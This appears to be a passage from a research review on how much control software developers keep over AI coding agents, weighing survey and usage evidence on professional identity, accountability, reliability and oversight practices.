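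Of the reasons developers give for keeping control, accountability is the hardest to reconcile with loose checking. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. A developer who approves such code takes the blame if it fails but can't explain why it was written that way. If developers wanted to approve code only so that they could answer for it, they would have little reason to value approving code they don't understand. They may still value being the person who decides.

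## Does professional identity predict how much control developers keep?

Developers who identify with a task are slightly less willing to let AI make decisions in it. But identity explains very little of the difference in how much control developers keep, and no study has shown that it is the cause.

The main evidence comes from Choudhuri and colleagues, who asked 448 Microsoft developers how strongly they identified with particular tasks and how much they would let AI do.

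### Where the Microsoft developers drew the line

The researchers coded each answer as the highest level of autonomy the developer would tolerate for a task. Someone who wanted AI to write tests but not to merge them without approval would count as level 3, where AI does the work and the developer approves it.

Of the 1,535 answers, 74% were at level 3 or below, 10% at level 4 (an optional veto) and 16% at level 5 (full automation).

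These shares depend on what people happened to write. About 8% of answers fell between two levels, and the researchers counted them at the lower one. Even if all of those had been between levels 3 and 4 and were counted at level 4 instead, about two-thirds of the answers would still be at level 3 or below. The line between levels 4 and 5 is less certain, because the survey didn't ask about vetoes. One developer counted at level 5 wanted a manager to be able to describe a test so that "AI handles it", but didn't say whether anyone could stop the AI.

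The typical answer also varied with the kind of work. It was level 3 for development, for quality and risk, and for infrastructure. It was level 2, where AI only makes suggestions, for design and planning and for "meta-work", which includes mentoring, learning, documentation and communication.

### What went with keeping control

Developers rated how much each task mattered, how strongly they identified with it, how accountable they felt for it and how much mental effort it took. The researchers expected higher ratings on the first three to go with less autonomy for AI, and higher mental effort to go with more. Their statistical model also included the kind of work and some traits of the developer, so each result shows the link between one factor and AI autonomy with the others held constant.

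In the table, a positive number in the second column means developers accepted more autonomy overall. The last two columns give odds ratios, and a ratio below 1 means developers were less likely to cross that boundary. All figures are for a rise of one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average. Statistically clear results are in bold.

| A higher rating for | Overall level accepted | Letting AI do the work (level 2 to 3) | Making approval optional (level 3 to 4) |
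|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the task | 0.06 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Identifying with the task | **−0.13** | 0.89 | **0.78** |
| Accountability for the task | −0.07 | **0.82** | 0.91 |
| Mental effort of the task | 0.05 | 0.97 | **1.20** |
| Experience with AI | **0.26** | 1.27 | **1.29** |
| Tolerance of risk | **0.33** | 1.40 | **1.46** |
| Experience in software | −0.10 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Identity was the only one of the four task ratings clearly linked to the overall level of control developers keep. Its effect was clearest at the decision-making boundary, where the developer's approval becomes optional.

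The odds ratio of 0.78 sounds larger than it is. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Since 26% of all answers went beyond level 3, that is a reasonable starting point for an illustration:

```
26% as odds:         0.26 ÷ 0.74  = 0.351
times 0.78:          0.351 × 0.78 = 0.274
back to a chance:    0.274 ÷ 1.274 = 21.5%
```

A developer with a 26% chance of making approval optional for one task would have about a 21.5% chance for a task they identified with one standard deviation more strongly. The margin of error on the odds ratio runs from 0.64 to 0.95, which puts the 21.5% figure between 18% and 25%. The researchers also checked their result with a simpler model that only separated answers above level 3 from the rest. That model's odds ratio was 0.85, which would give 23%.

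The kind of work made a much bigger difference. In the simpler model, the odds of going beyond level 3 were 60% lower for design and planning than for development (odds ratio 0.40), which would reduce a 26% chance to about 12%.

Accountability had its clearest link at the earlier boundary, where AI starts to do the work itself. Choudhuri and colleagues compare the two boundaries to locks on a canal, with accountability as the first gate and identity as the second, but their results don't support such a neat division. At the first boundary, the margin of error is 0.70 to 0.98 for accountability and 0.74 to 1.07 for identity, so the two effects could easily be the same size. The margins overlap in the same way at the second boundary. At each boundary, one result is statistically significant and the other just misses significance, but that doesn't show that the two effects differ.

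One quotation used to illustrate the role of identity is also about accountability. The developer wanted people to make the final decisions when the stakes were high, because "the responsibility should remain with experienced professionals".

The importance of a task had no clear link with how much control developers kept. This doesn't fit well with the argument from quality, because developers who keep control to prevent harmful mistakes should keep more of it over important tasks. Developers may have rated nearly all their work as important, which would leave too little variation for a link to show.

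Years of experience in software had no clear link to how much control developers kept, either. If professional identity grows stronger over a career, more experienced developers should keep more control. The estimate is slightly in that direction, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction.

### How little the survey explains

All the factors in the model, including the kind of work, explain 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted. This rises to 49% when the model also accounts for each developer's overall tendency to accept more or less autonomy than others. The survey's questions didn't capture the reasons for these individual tendencies. The remaining half is unexplained.

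Identity accounts for only a small part of the 7%. In this type of model, a factor adds roughly the square of its coefficient to the total variation. Identity's coefficient is 0.13, so it contributes about 0.017 of a total of about 6.5, or less than 1%.

The true share could be larger. Developers rated identity with a single question, and their level of control was inferred from a sentence or two of free text. Both measures are imprecise, which would make a real link look weaker. The model also compares tasks within the same kind of work. If developers identify strongly with design and hardly at all with setting up servers, some of the influence of identity will appear in the model as an effect of design. But developers had other reasons to be careful with design, and one said that misalignment in it "can derail entire projects".

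Professional identity could also explain part of the 42 points. The survey asked how strongly people identified with particular tasks, not how much being a programmer mattered to them in general. Someone who thinks of software as a craft might want control of everything, and that would appear in the model only as a personal tendency. The effects of a strict team or a bad experience with an agent would appear the same way.

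Some of the consistency may come from the method. When a developer named several tasks in one response, the researchers split it into separate answers. A single sentence about wanting to approve both new code and bug fixes could therefore count as two answers that agree.

### Why the link does not show that identity causes caution

The survey's measure of task identity combines how far developers identify with a task and how far they enjoy it for its own sake. These often go together, but a developer may enjoy writing small scripts without feeling that this defines them, or may see security reviews as central to their professional standing and still find them tedious. A single rating can't show which of the two is linked to keeping control.

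Having control could also lead developers to identify with their work, since controlling something is one way people come to feel that it is theirs. A developer might take charge of the online shop's payment service after a bad outage and identify with it only after years of maintaining it.

Skill could explain both why developers identify with a task and why they keep control over it. People tend to identify with work they are good at, and they are also more likely to notice an agent's mistakes in that work and to gain less from its help. The survey recorded years of experience but not how good people were at each task.

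All the answers also came from one company that encourages AI use, and developers with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. Ulloa and colleagues, whose work Choudhuri and colleagues cite, found that product managers were also less willing to hand over work they identified with. This makes the link less likely to be unique to programmers, but it doesn't show what causes it.

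### Differences between people and between tasks

Wu and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how independently they let agents work in practice on 11 development activities. The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in the ratings came from differences between respondents and how much from differences between activities.

Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much control developers kept, and differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3%, which neither explained, includes personal patterns, such as one developer who gives the agent a lot of freedom with tests but watches it closely on security, and another who does the opposite. Even in testing, where agents most often had a lot of freedom, 12% of developers supervised them closely, and 13% let them work independently in planning, where agents least often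 had that freedom.

This seems to contradict the Microsoft survey, in which acceptance of more autonomy varied greatly with the kind of work. The odds of accepting more autonomy were 0.42 times as high for design and planning as for development, and 0.33 times as high for meta-work as for development.

Putting the results in the same form removes much of the contradiction. An odds ratio compares two averages, while a share of the variation also depends on how widely people differ around those averages. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 53% of developers gave agents high autonomy in testing and 34% did so in planning. The odds ratio for planning relative to testing is therefore about 0.46, close to the Microsoft figure for design, although these two activities differed the most of the 11 in the survey.

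The Microsoft results can be converted too. On that model's scale, meta-work is about 1.1 points below development, while developers typically differ from the average developer by about 1.6 points. In both surveys, answers vary by task, but they vary more from one developer to another.

The remaining difference may come from what each study asked. The Microsoft survey included work such as mentoring, which some developers didn't want AI involved in. One called it "a human thing that shouldn't be handed off to technology". Wu and colleagues asked about work with coding agents and left out activities that a respondent marked as not applicable, which may have removed some of the firmest refusals.

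The Microsoft developers were also describing what they would accept in the coming years, while Wu and colleagues' respondents were describing what they had granted in the past month. A developer might believe that design needs more supervision than testing but use the same permission settings for both because changing them is a nuisance.

The large differences between people may not reflect professional identity, because Wu and colleagues didn't measure it and people differ in many other ways. In the Microsoft survey, risk tolerance was more than twice as strongly linked as identity to how much autonomy developers accepted. One developer with the lowest score for risk tolerance wanted to be personally confident that technical work was correct, and wrote, "I don't usually get that confidence when leaning heavily on [AI]". This caution about errors may have nothing to do with feeling like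 a craftsman.

Workplaces differ too. Wu and colleagues' respondents included freelancers, employees handling confidential code and people working on safety-critical systems. Some probably had to follow rules about what an agent may do, while others set their own. The Microsoft developers all had the same employer and still differed widely, so company policy can't fully explain the variation, though teams within a company have their own rules. People also use rating scales differently, and someone who tends to avoid high numbers will look cautious about everything.

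### The same code with a different label

Experiments can show developers identical code and change only what they are told about its origin. If developers still review the code more harshly when told that an AI wrote it, the code's quality can't be the reason.

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers a piece of Python code that another engineer had supposedly written either with or without AI. Those who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger when the author was a woman or an older worker.

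Good code is weaker evidence of a person's skill if a machine may have written much of it, so a lower competence rating isn't necessarily prejudice against AI. This doesn't explain why ratings fell more for women and older workers, but bias against them isn't evidence of a threatened professional identity either.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, found no detectable penalty for engineers described as having used AI. In October and November 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said that the author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer. The AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a drop of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06. The label also made no detectable difference to ratings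 of the code.

The experiment was sensitive enough to find other biases, since reviewers rated the same code as worse when the author was junior. But the AI label was only a sentence in a short message, and the researchers didn't check whether everyone had read it. Some people clearly had, because AI came up in 12% of the written comments on code with the label and 3% of those on code without it.

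The two results are more consistent than they seem. Butler and colleagues appear to describe the same experiment as Acar and colleagues, and report that the penalty came entirely from engineers who hadn't adopted AI. Those who had rated the two kinds of author almost the same. At Microsoft, 98% of the participants used AI to write code. Engineers who avoid AI may feel that it threatens what they are good at, or they may know less about what it can do. Either way, most people who use coding agents have already adopted AI, so a general prejudice against the label is unlikely to explain why they insist on approving an agent's work.

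Rating code is also different from deciding whether to approve it. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested that decision more directly. It asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed revision, which was either correct or incorrect and was labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

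A 2020 experiment did find a difference. Huang, Leach and others (not the team that observed developers working with agents) showed 37 students code changes labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. According to Rahman and colleagues, the students accepted the changes labelled as the machine's less often, though the effect was small. The machine was supposedly an automatic repair tool from before today's language models, so the students may have been right to doubt it. But the tool also worked without a human author, so it resembles a coding agent more than the assisted engineers in the Microsoft experiment do.

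In the eye-tracking experiment in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, people had written all the code, including the code labelled as AI-generated. In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 32 reviewers said they had judged the code with that label by different criteria because they expected different mistakes. Those with little trust in AI looked for faulty logic, while those with more trust looked at style and consistency. One game developer assumed that a person who wrote strangely complex code probably had a reason for it, but didn't assume the same of AI.

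These small effects contrast with Rahman and colleagues' survey, in which 64.9% of reviewers said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. Respondents may be thinking of the AI-written changes they have received, which may have been worse, whereas the experiments hold the code constant. If so, much of the distrust is a judgment about quality and should fade as the quality improves.

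### What would count as evidence of identity

Label experiments test for bias against AI's work, which is only indirectly related to identity. They also use other people's code. A developer who accepts an AI-written change to a stranger's code might react differently if an agent took over a service they had built.

No published experiment appears to have threatened programmers' sense of professional identity and then measured how much control they kept. Most research on such threats consists of interviews. Melegati describes a study by Schmitt and colleagues of 11 engineers at one company, in which juniors felt that AI threatened their ownership of the work, while seniors felt it threatened their responsibility for the code and their control over it. In a case study of the psychological costs of adopting AI, Alami and colleagues found that AI disrupted software professionals' craft identity,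 but they didn't test whether people who felt this disruption kept more control.

Researchers could test the identity explanation directly and fairly easily. One group of developers would read an article arguing that AI has made programming skill worthless, and a second group would read an article on an unrelated subject. Everyone would then decide how much freedom to give an agent on several tasks, with the same information about how often it makes mistakes. The results would support the identity explanation if the first group kept more control, especially over tasks they had earlier described as part of who they are. The first article might also make people afraid for their jobs, so a third group should read about job losses unrelated to skill.

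The researchers should also ask about enjoyment and identity separately, because a developer can enjoy a task without seeing it as part of who they are.

Researchers could also ask developers whether they would let a trusted colleague, or an agent with an equally good record, make a change to the payment service. A developer who wants to write the code themselves would turn down both. One who thinks people should do the programming would accept the colleague and refuse the agent, but so would one who wants somebody to share the blame, or who wants whoever wrote the code to be around next month to explain it. To rule out those last two reasons, the researchers would have to promise that another team would answer for the change and maintain it. If a developer still insisted on approving the agent's work but not the colleague's, identity would be one of the few explanations left.

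## Have developers given up control as agents improved?

Developers now give agents bigger tasks than in 2025 and approve fewer of their individual actions, but most still think a person should decide whether code is ready to ship.

Developers who keep control because agents make mistakes should give up some of it as agents improve, while those who keep it for reasons of accountability or identity have less cause to change. Agents became much more reliable in November 2025, so comparing developers before and after that date is a rough test of which reasons matter. The test is rough because no published study appears to have followed the same developers over that period, and other things changed besides the agents.

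### Checking the habits of 2025 against answers from 2026

Ververs and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They used what Hashimoto, Ronacher, Steinberger and Willison had written in 2025 to predict whether the four would have said that each of 19 kinds of work should be done by the human, the agent, or both about equally. The writings supported a prediction for 15 of them.

In the summer of 2026, 171 users of coding agents rated the same kinds of work on a scale from 1 (the human alone) to 5 (the agent alone). The researchers counted an average between 2.5 and 3.5 as shared work, anything lower as human work and anything higher as agent work. If the margin of error crossed either cutoff, they called the result inconclusive.

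Eleven predictions held, two were inconclusive and two were wrong. These are some of the averages, along with those of the 69 respondents who didn't use agents:

| Kind of work | Expected from the 2025 writings | Users, 2026 | Non-users, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging that a change is ready to ship | Human | 1.71 | 1.30 |
| Deciding when and why to clean up code | Human | 2.13 | 1.57 |
| Judging which information matters for a task | Human | 2.75 | 1.85 |
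| Splitting work into chunks a person can review | Human | 3.21 | 2.35 |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | Shared | 3.01 | 2.54 |
| Writing code and checking it with tests | Agent | 3.72 | 2.41 |
| Building throwaway prototypes | Agent | 4.17 | 2.92 |

The two wrong predictions were about judging which information matters and splitting up the work. Developers used to do both themselves but now share them with agents. In 2025, Ronacher wrote that developers had to keep learning how to "bring the right information to the context", for example by pointing the agent to existing code. The researchers think the shift happened because agents have become better at finding information and planning. Developers had done both tasks partly to make up for agents' weaknesses, so reasons for keeping control that depend on those weaknesses should stop applying here first.

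On average, developers prefer shared control, but many individuals favor either the human or the agent. For judging which information matters, 46% of users still preferred the human, 28% preferred the agent, and only 26% chose both equally.

People are still accountable for the result, and they still make the decisions most closely tied to that accountability, such as what a task must achieve and what counts as evidence that code works. Developers may keep these decisions because they answer for the result, but they may also keep them because agents still have too little information about what the business wants.

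The method could also miss a lot of change. A quarter of users gave the agent at least an equal part in deciding when to clean up code, yet the prediction that this was human work still held. That share may have been much smaller in 2025, but the four engineers gave no ratings, so we can't compare the two.

### Why four well-known engineers are a weak baseline

The researchers chose the four developers partly for their reputations, and all four adopted agents early. Most developers in 2025 probably gave agents less to do than these four did. If so, even where a prediction held in 2026, ordinary developers may have greatly increased the work they gave agents, catching up with these four.

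The four also disagreed with each other. Willison wanted agents confined to a secure environment with limited access to files and the internet, while Steinberger was building an AI assistant with "full access to everything on all my computers". The researchers made no prediction about who should design such safety limits. Some of their predictions have little support. For example, only Willison wrote explicitly about having agents trace how code works, and the researchers call their support for that prediction weak.

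Some of the posts are also from December 2025, a month after agents improved, so the baseline isn't entirely from before the improvement. And the posts mostly describe what the engineers did, whereas the survey asked who should do the work.

Following one person over time avoids some of these problems. In 2025, Willison insisted on delivering code proven to work. In October of that year, he was already running agents without approving their actions, on tasks where he was confident that nobody could slip them malicious instructions. He wrote in August 2026 that reading every line had never been the best way to check a change, but this doesn't necessarily mean he had become less cautious. Both before and after agents improved, he seems to have cared more about evidence that the code works than about approving each step.

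### What non-users think

Non-users leaned much more towards the human than users did on nearly every kind of work, though they ranked the kinds in a similar order. None of the four predictions that the agent should do the work held for non-users. For writing code and checking it with tests, 59% of non-users preferred the human, compared with 15% of users.

Using agents may make people more willing to hand over work, or people who are already willing may be more likely to start using agents. Both are probably true. 68% of users said they let AI tools do more of their work as they gained experience with them, which supports the first explanation.

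Heavy users were about as likely as light users to worry about becoming too reliant on AI, and 58% of agent users had this worry. Experience with a capable agent can reassure developers about the agent's mistakes but not about losing their own skills, so better agents won't remove this reason for keeping control.

### Approving fewer actions and interrupting more often

Developers have relaxed action approval more clearly than any other form of control. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

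Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users keep supervising the agent, but switch from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but some of the extra interruptions may have a simpler cause. When an agent pauses before every command, a developer can correct it during a pause, but without those pauses the developer has to interrupt it to make the same correction. The records also can't show whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns.

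By Claude's own classification, users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 7% of cases, they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or releasing the code. So people seem to step in far more often because the agent needs help than because they want to do the work themselves.

These figures compare newer users with experienced ones, so they don't measure the effect of better agents. People who dislike working with Claude Code rarely reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group was probably keener from the start. Anthropic did track the longest turns, the top one in a thousand, over time. They grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed along with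 better models. But the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new people were joining.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers believe that agents can safely work with less supervision. Its records are still better evidence of what people do than people's own estimates would be, but they don't cover the kind of control that most of the developers' reasons are about. A developer can let an agent run every command needed to add a retry limit to the payment service and still refuse to merge the change without reading it.

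Later records will be even weaker evidence of developers' choices. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code has approved actions automatically in new sessions on individual and team plans since 14 August, unless the user or employer had chosen another setting. A separate AI check blocks actions that look dangerous. Any increase in automatic approval may only mean that people kept the new default, as many probably kept the old one.

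The announcement also reports that users accepted 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed. Anthropic takes the high acceptance rate as a sign that many people click without reading, though most of the requests were probably harmless. The rejected plans suggest that the same users still want a say in larger decisions. A plan for the retry limit, for example, might cover what happens to an order after the third failure. Some of these rejections may only have been requests for small changes.

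### Bigger tasks and new kinds of users

The tasks people give to agents have grown quickly in size. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In December 2025, 2.1% of people with individual accounts sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. An AI model estimated the hours for a small sample of users who had let OpenAI train on their data. The researchers all work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors.

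Users were counted if they made even one big request a month, and the figures don't show whether anyone reviewed the results. But the first message in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work, which suggests that users kept directing the agent by following a large request with smaller corrections.

Many of the new users aren't developers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports the number of non-developers using Codex with individual accounts was 137 times higher in early June 2026 than in August 2025. A shop owner who can't program may ask for an entire website in one message and accept it without looking at the code. That adds to the number of large requests, but the shop owner hasn't given up any control, because they could never read code.

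In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of respondents who used agents at work also rose, from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026. The later survey was smaller. SecurityBrief's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) reports that it had 1,100 respondents and that most organisations still limited what agents could do on their own. Our World in Data notes that frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see its surveys, and that the main 2026 survey changed its question about AI, so the comparison is hard to continue.

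Such rapid growth can hide changes in how much control individual developers keep. Suppose 31 of every 100 developers used agents in 2025 and, on average, rated the independence they allowed them at 4 out of 5. A year later, those 31 average 4.5, but 28 more cautious developers have started using agents and average 3. The overall average has fallen to about 3.8, although nobody has become more cautious. So even if surveys of agent users find little change, many of those who already used agents in 2025 may have given up a good deal of control.

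### Pressure from employers and too much to read

Developers can also give up control without trusting agents more. Stack Overflow found that 50% of senior executives used agents every day, compared with 40% of developers, and says executives' support is shaping which tools companies use. One respondent to Wu and colleagues thought AI was adding more work than it saved, but wrote, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it."

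OpenAI's staff are an example of how much an employer can affect the way people use agents. In one week of June 2026, about 64% of individual users outside the company never ran more than one agent at a time, compared with 11% of its staff. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the models' quality mattered, people would use them in similar ways wherever they were available. OpenAI encourages its staff to use AI, trains them, and doesn't limit how much they use. Its staff also know the models unusually well, so encouragement is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

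Workload, like trust, can reduce how much code developers review. Three-quarters of the developers in METR's trial in early 2025 said they read every line of AI-generated code. In the late summer of 2026, only 52% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of it, a lower standard than reading every line. The two groups are very different, because METR's 16 developers were working on open-source projects they knew well, while many of the later respondents were freelancers. If reading has declined, trust is only one possible cause, since most of the later respondents said line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code.

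Developers who more often approved code they didn't fully understand tended to feel slightly more pressure to keep up with other people. This suggests that trust isn't the main reason developers check less, because if it were, those who check less should also worry less.

### What would make developers give agents more freedom

Wu and colleagues' respondents most often said they would give agents more autonomy if the agents were reliable, a condition that appeared in 66% of answers. They wanted agents to get the work right, check it and remember how the project works. One wanted an agent that "understands my codebase, not just code". If these answers are sincere, the developers can be expected to give up control as agents improve.

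But 59% of the answers asked for at least one of three other things:

- **Observable agents (35%)** show what they are doing and why. One developer wanted "a persistent, reviewable action log".
- **Bounded agents (34%)** work within limits, such as rules about which files they may change or what data they may see.
- **Reversible agents (19%)** work in a way that lets people limit or undo the damage from a mistake.

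In at least a quarter of the answers, respondents asked for both reliability and something from this list. The respondent who suggested the three words would trust an agent with much more if it was very unlikely to cause "a large, silent failure".

A more capable model doesn't meet most of these demands by itself. Suppose an agent at the online shop sends 2,000 customers a refund they aren't owed. A better agent would do this less often, but the shop would still have to set the permissions that determine whether the agent can send refunds at all. It would also need records and alarms so that someone notices the same day, and an agreement with the bank that lets it get the money back.

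Companies limit what trusted employees can do for the same reason. Even a good accountant may need a second signature for a large payment. Many of these demands would therefore remain even if agents worked as well as a trusted colleague, and they have little to do with professional identity. A company could meet them with backups, access rules and logs, and its developers might then hand over more work even if the model didn't improve.

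Better models would help with some of the demands. Developers want agents to ask instead of guessing and to be candid about their work, and both depend on how the model behaves. The researchers counted these requests as part of being observable. But better models could also make the other demands more pressing. Developers will give a more reliable agent larger tasks, so its rare failures may do more damage, and people who seldom see a failure get less practice at spotting one.

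Limits and visibility into what the agent does seem to matter particularly for autonomy. The survey also asked developers what one thing they would fix or add to their agents. Among the 90 people who answered both questions, 64% mentioned reliability when asked about autonomy and 61% when asked for one change. For limits, the shares were 32% and 12%, and for visibility, 28% and 14%. These gaps may partly reflect that the second question allowed only one wish.

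The question about autonomy was a poor way to find out about the other reasons for control. Asking developers what would make them willing to give up control encourages them to list improvements to the agents. Developers who write code for pleasure have no improvement to ask for, and those whose employers require a signature would need a change in company rules. Their absence from the list therefore doesn't show that such developers are rare.
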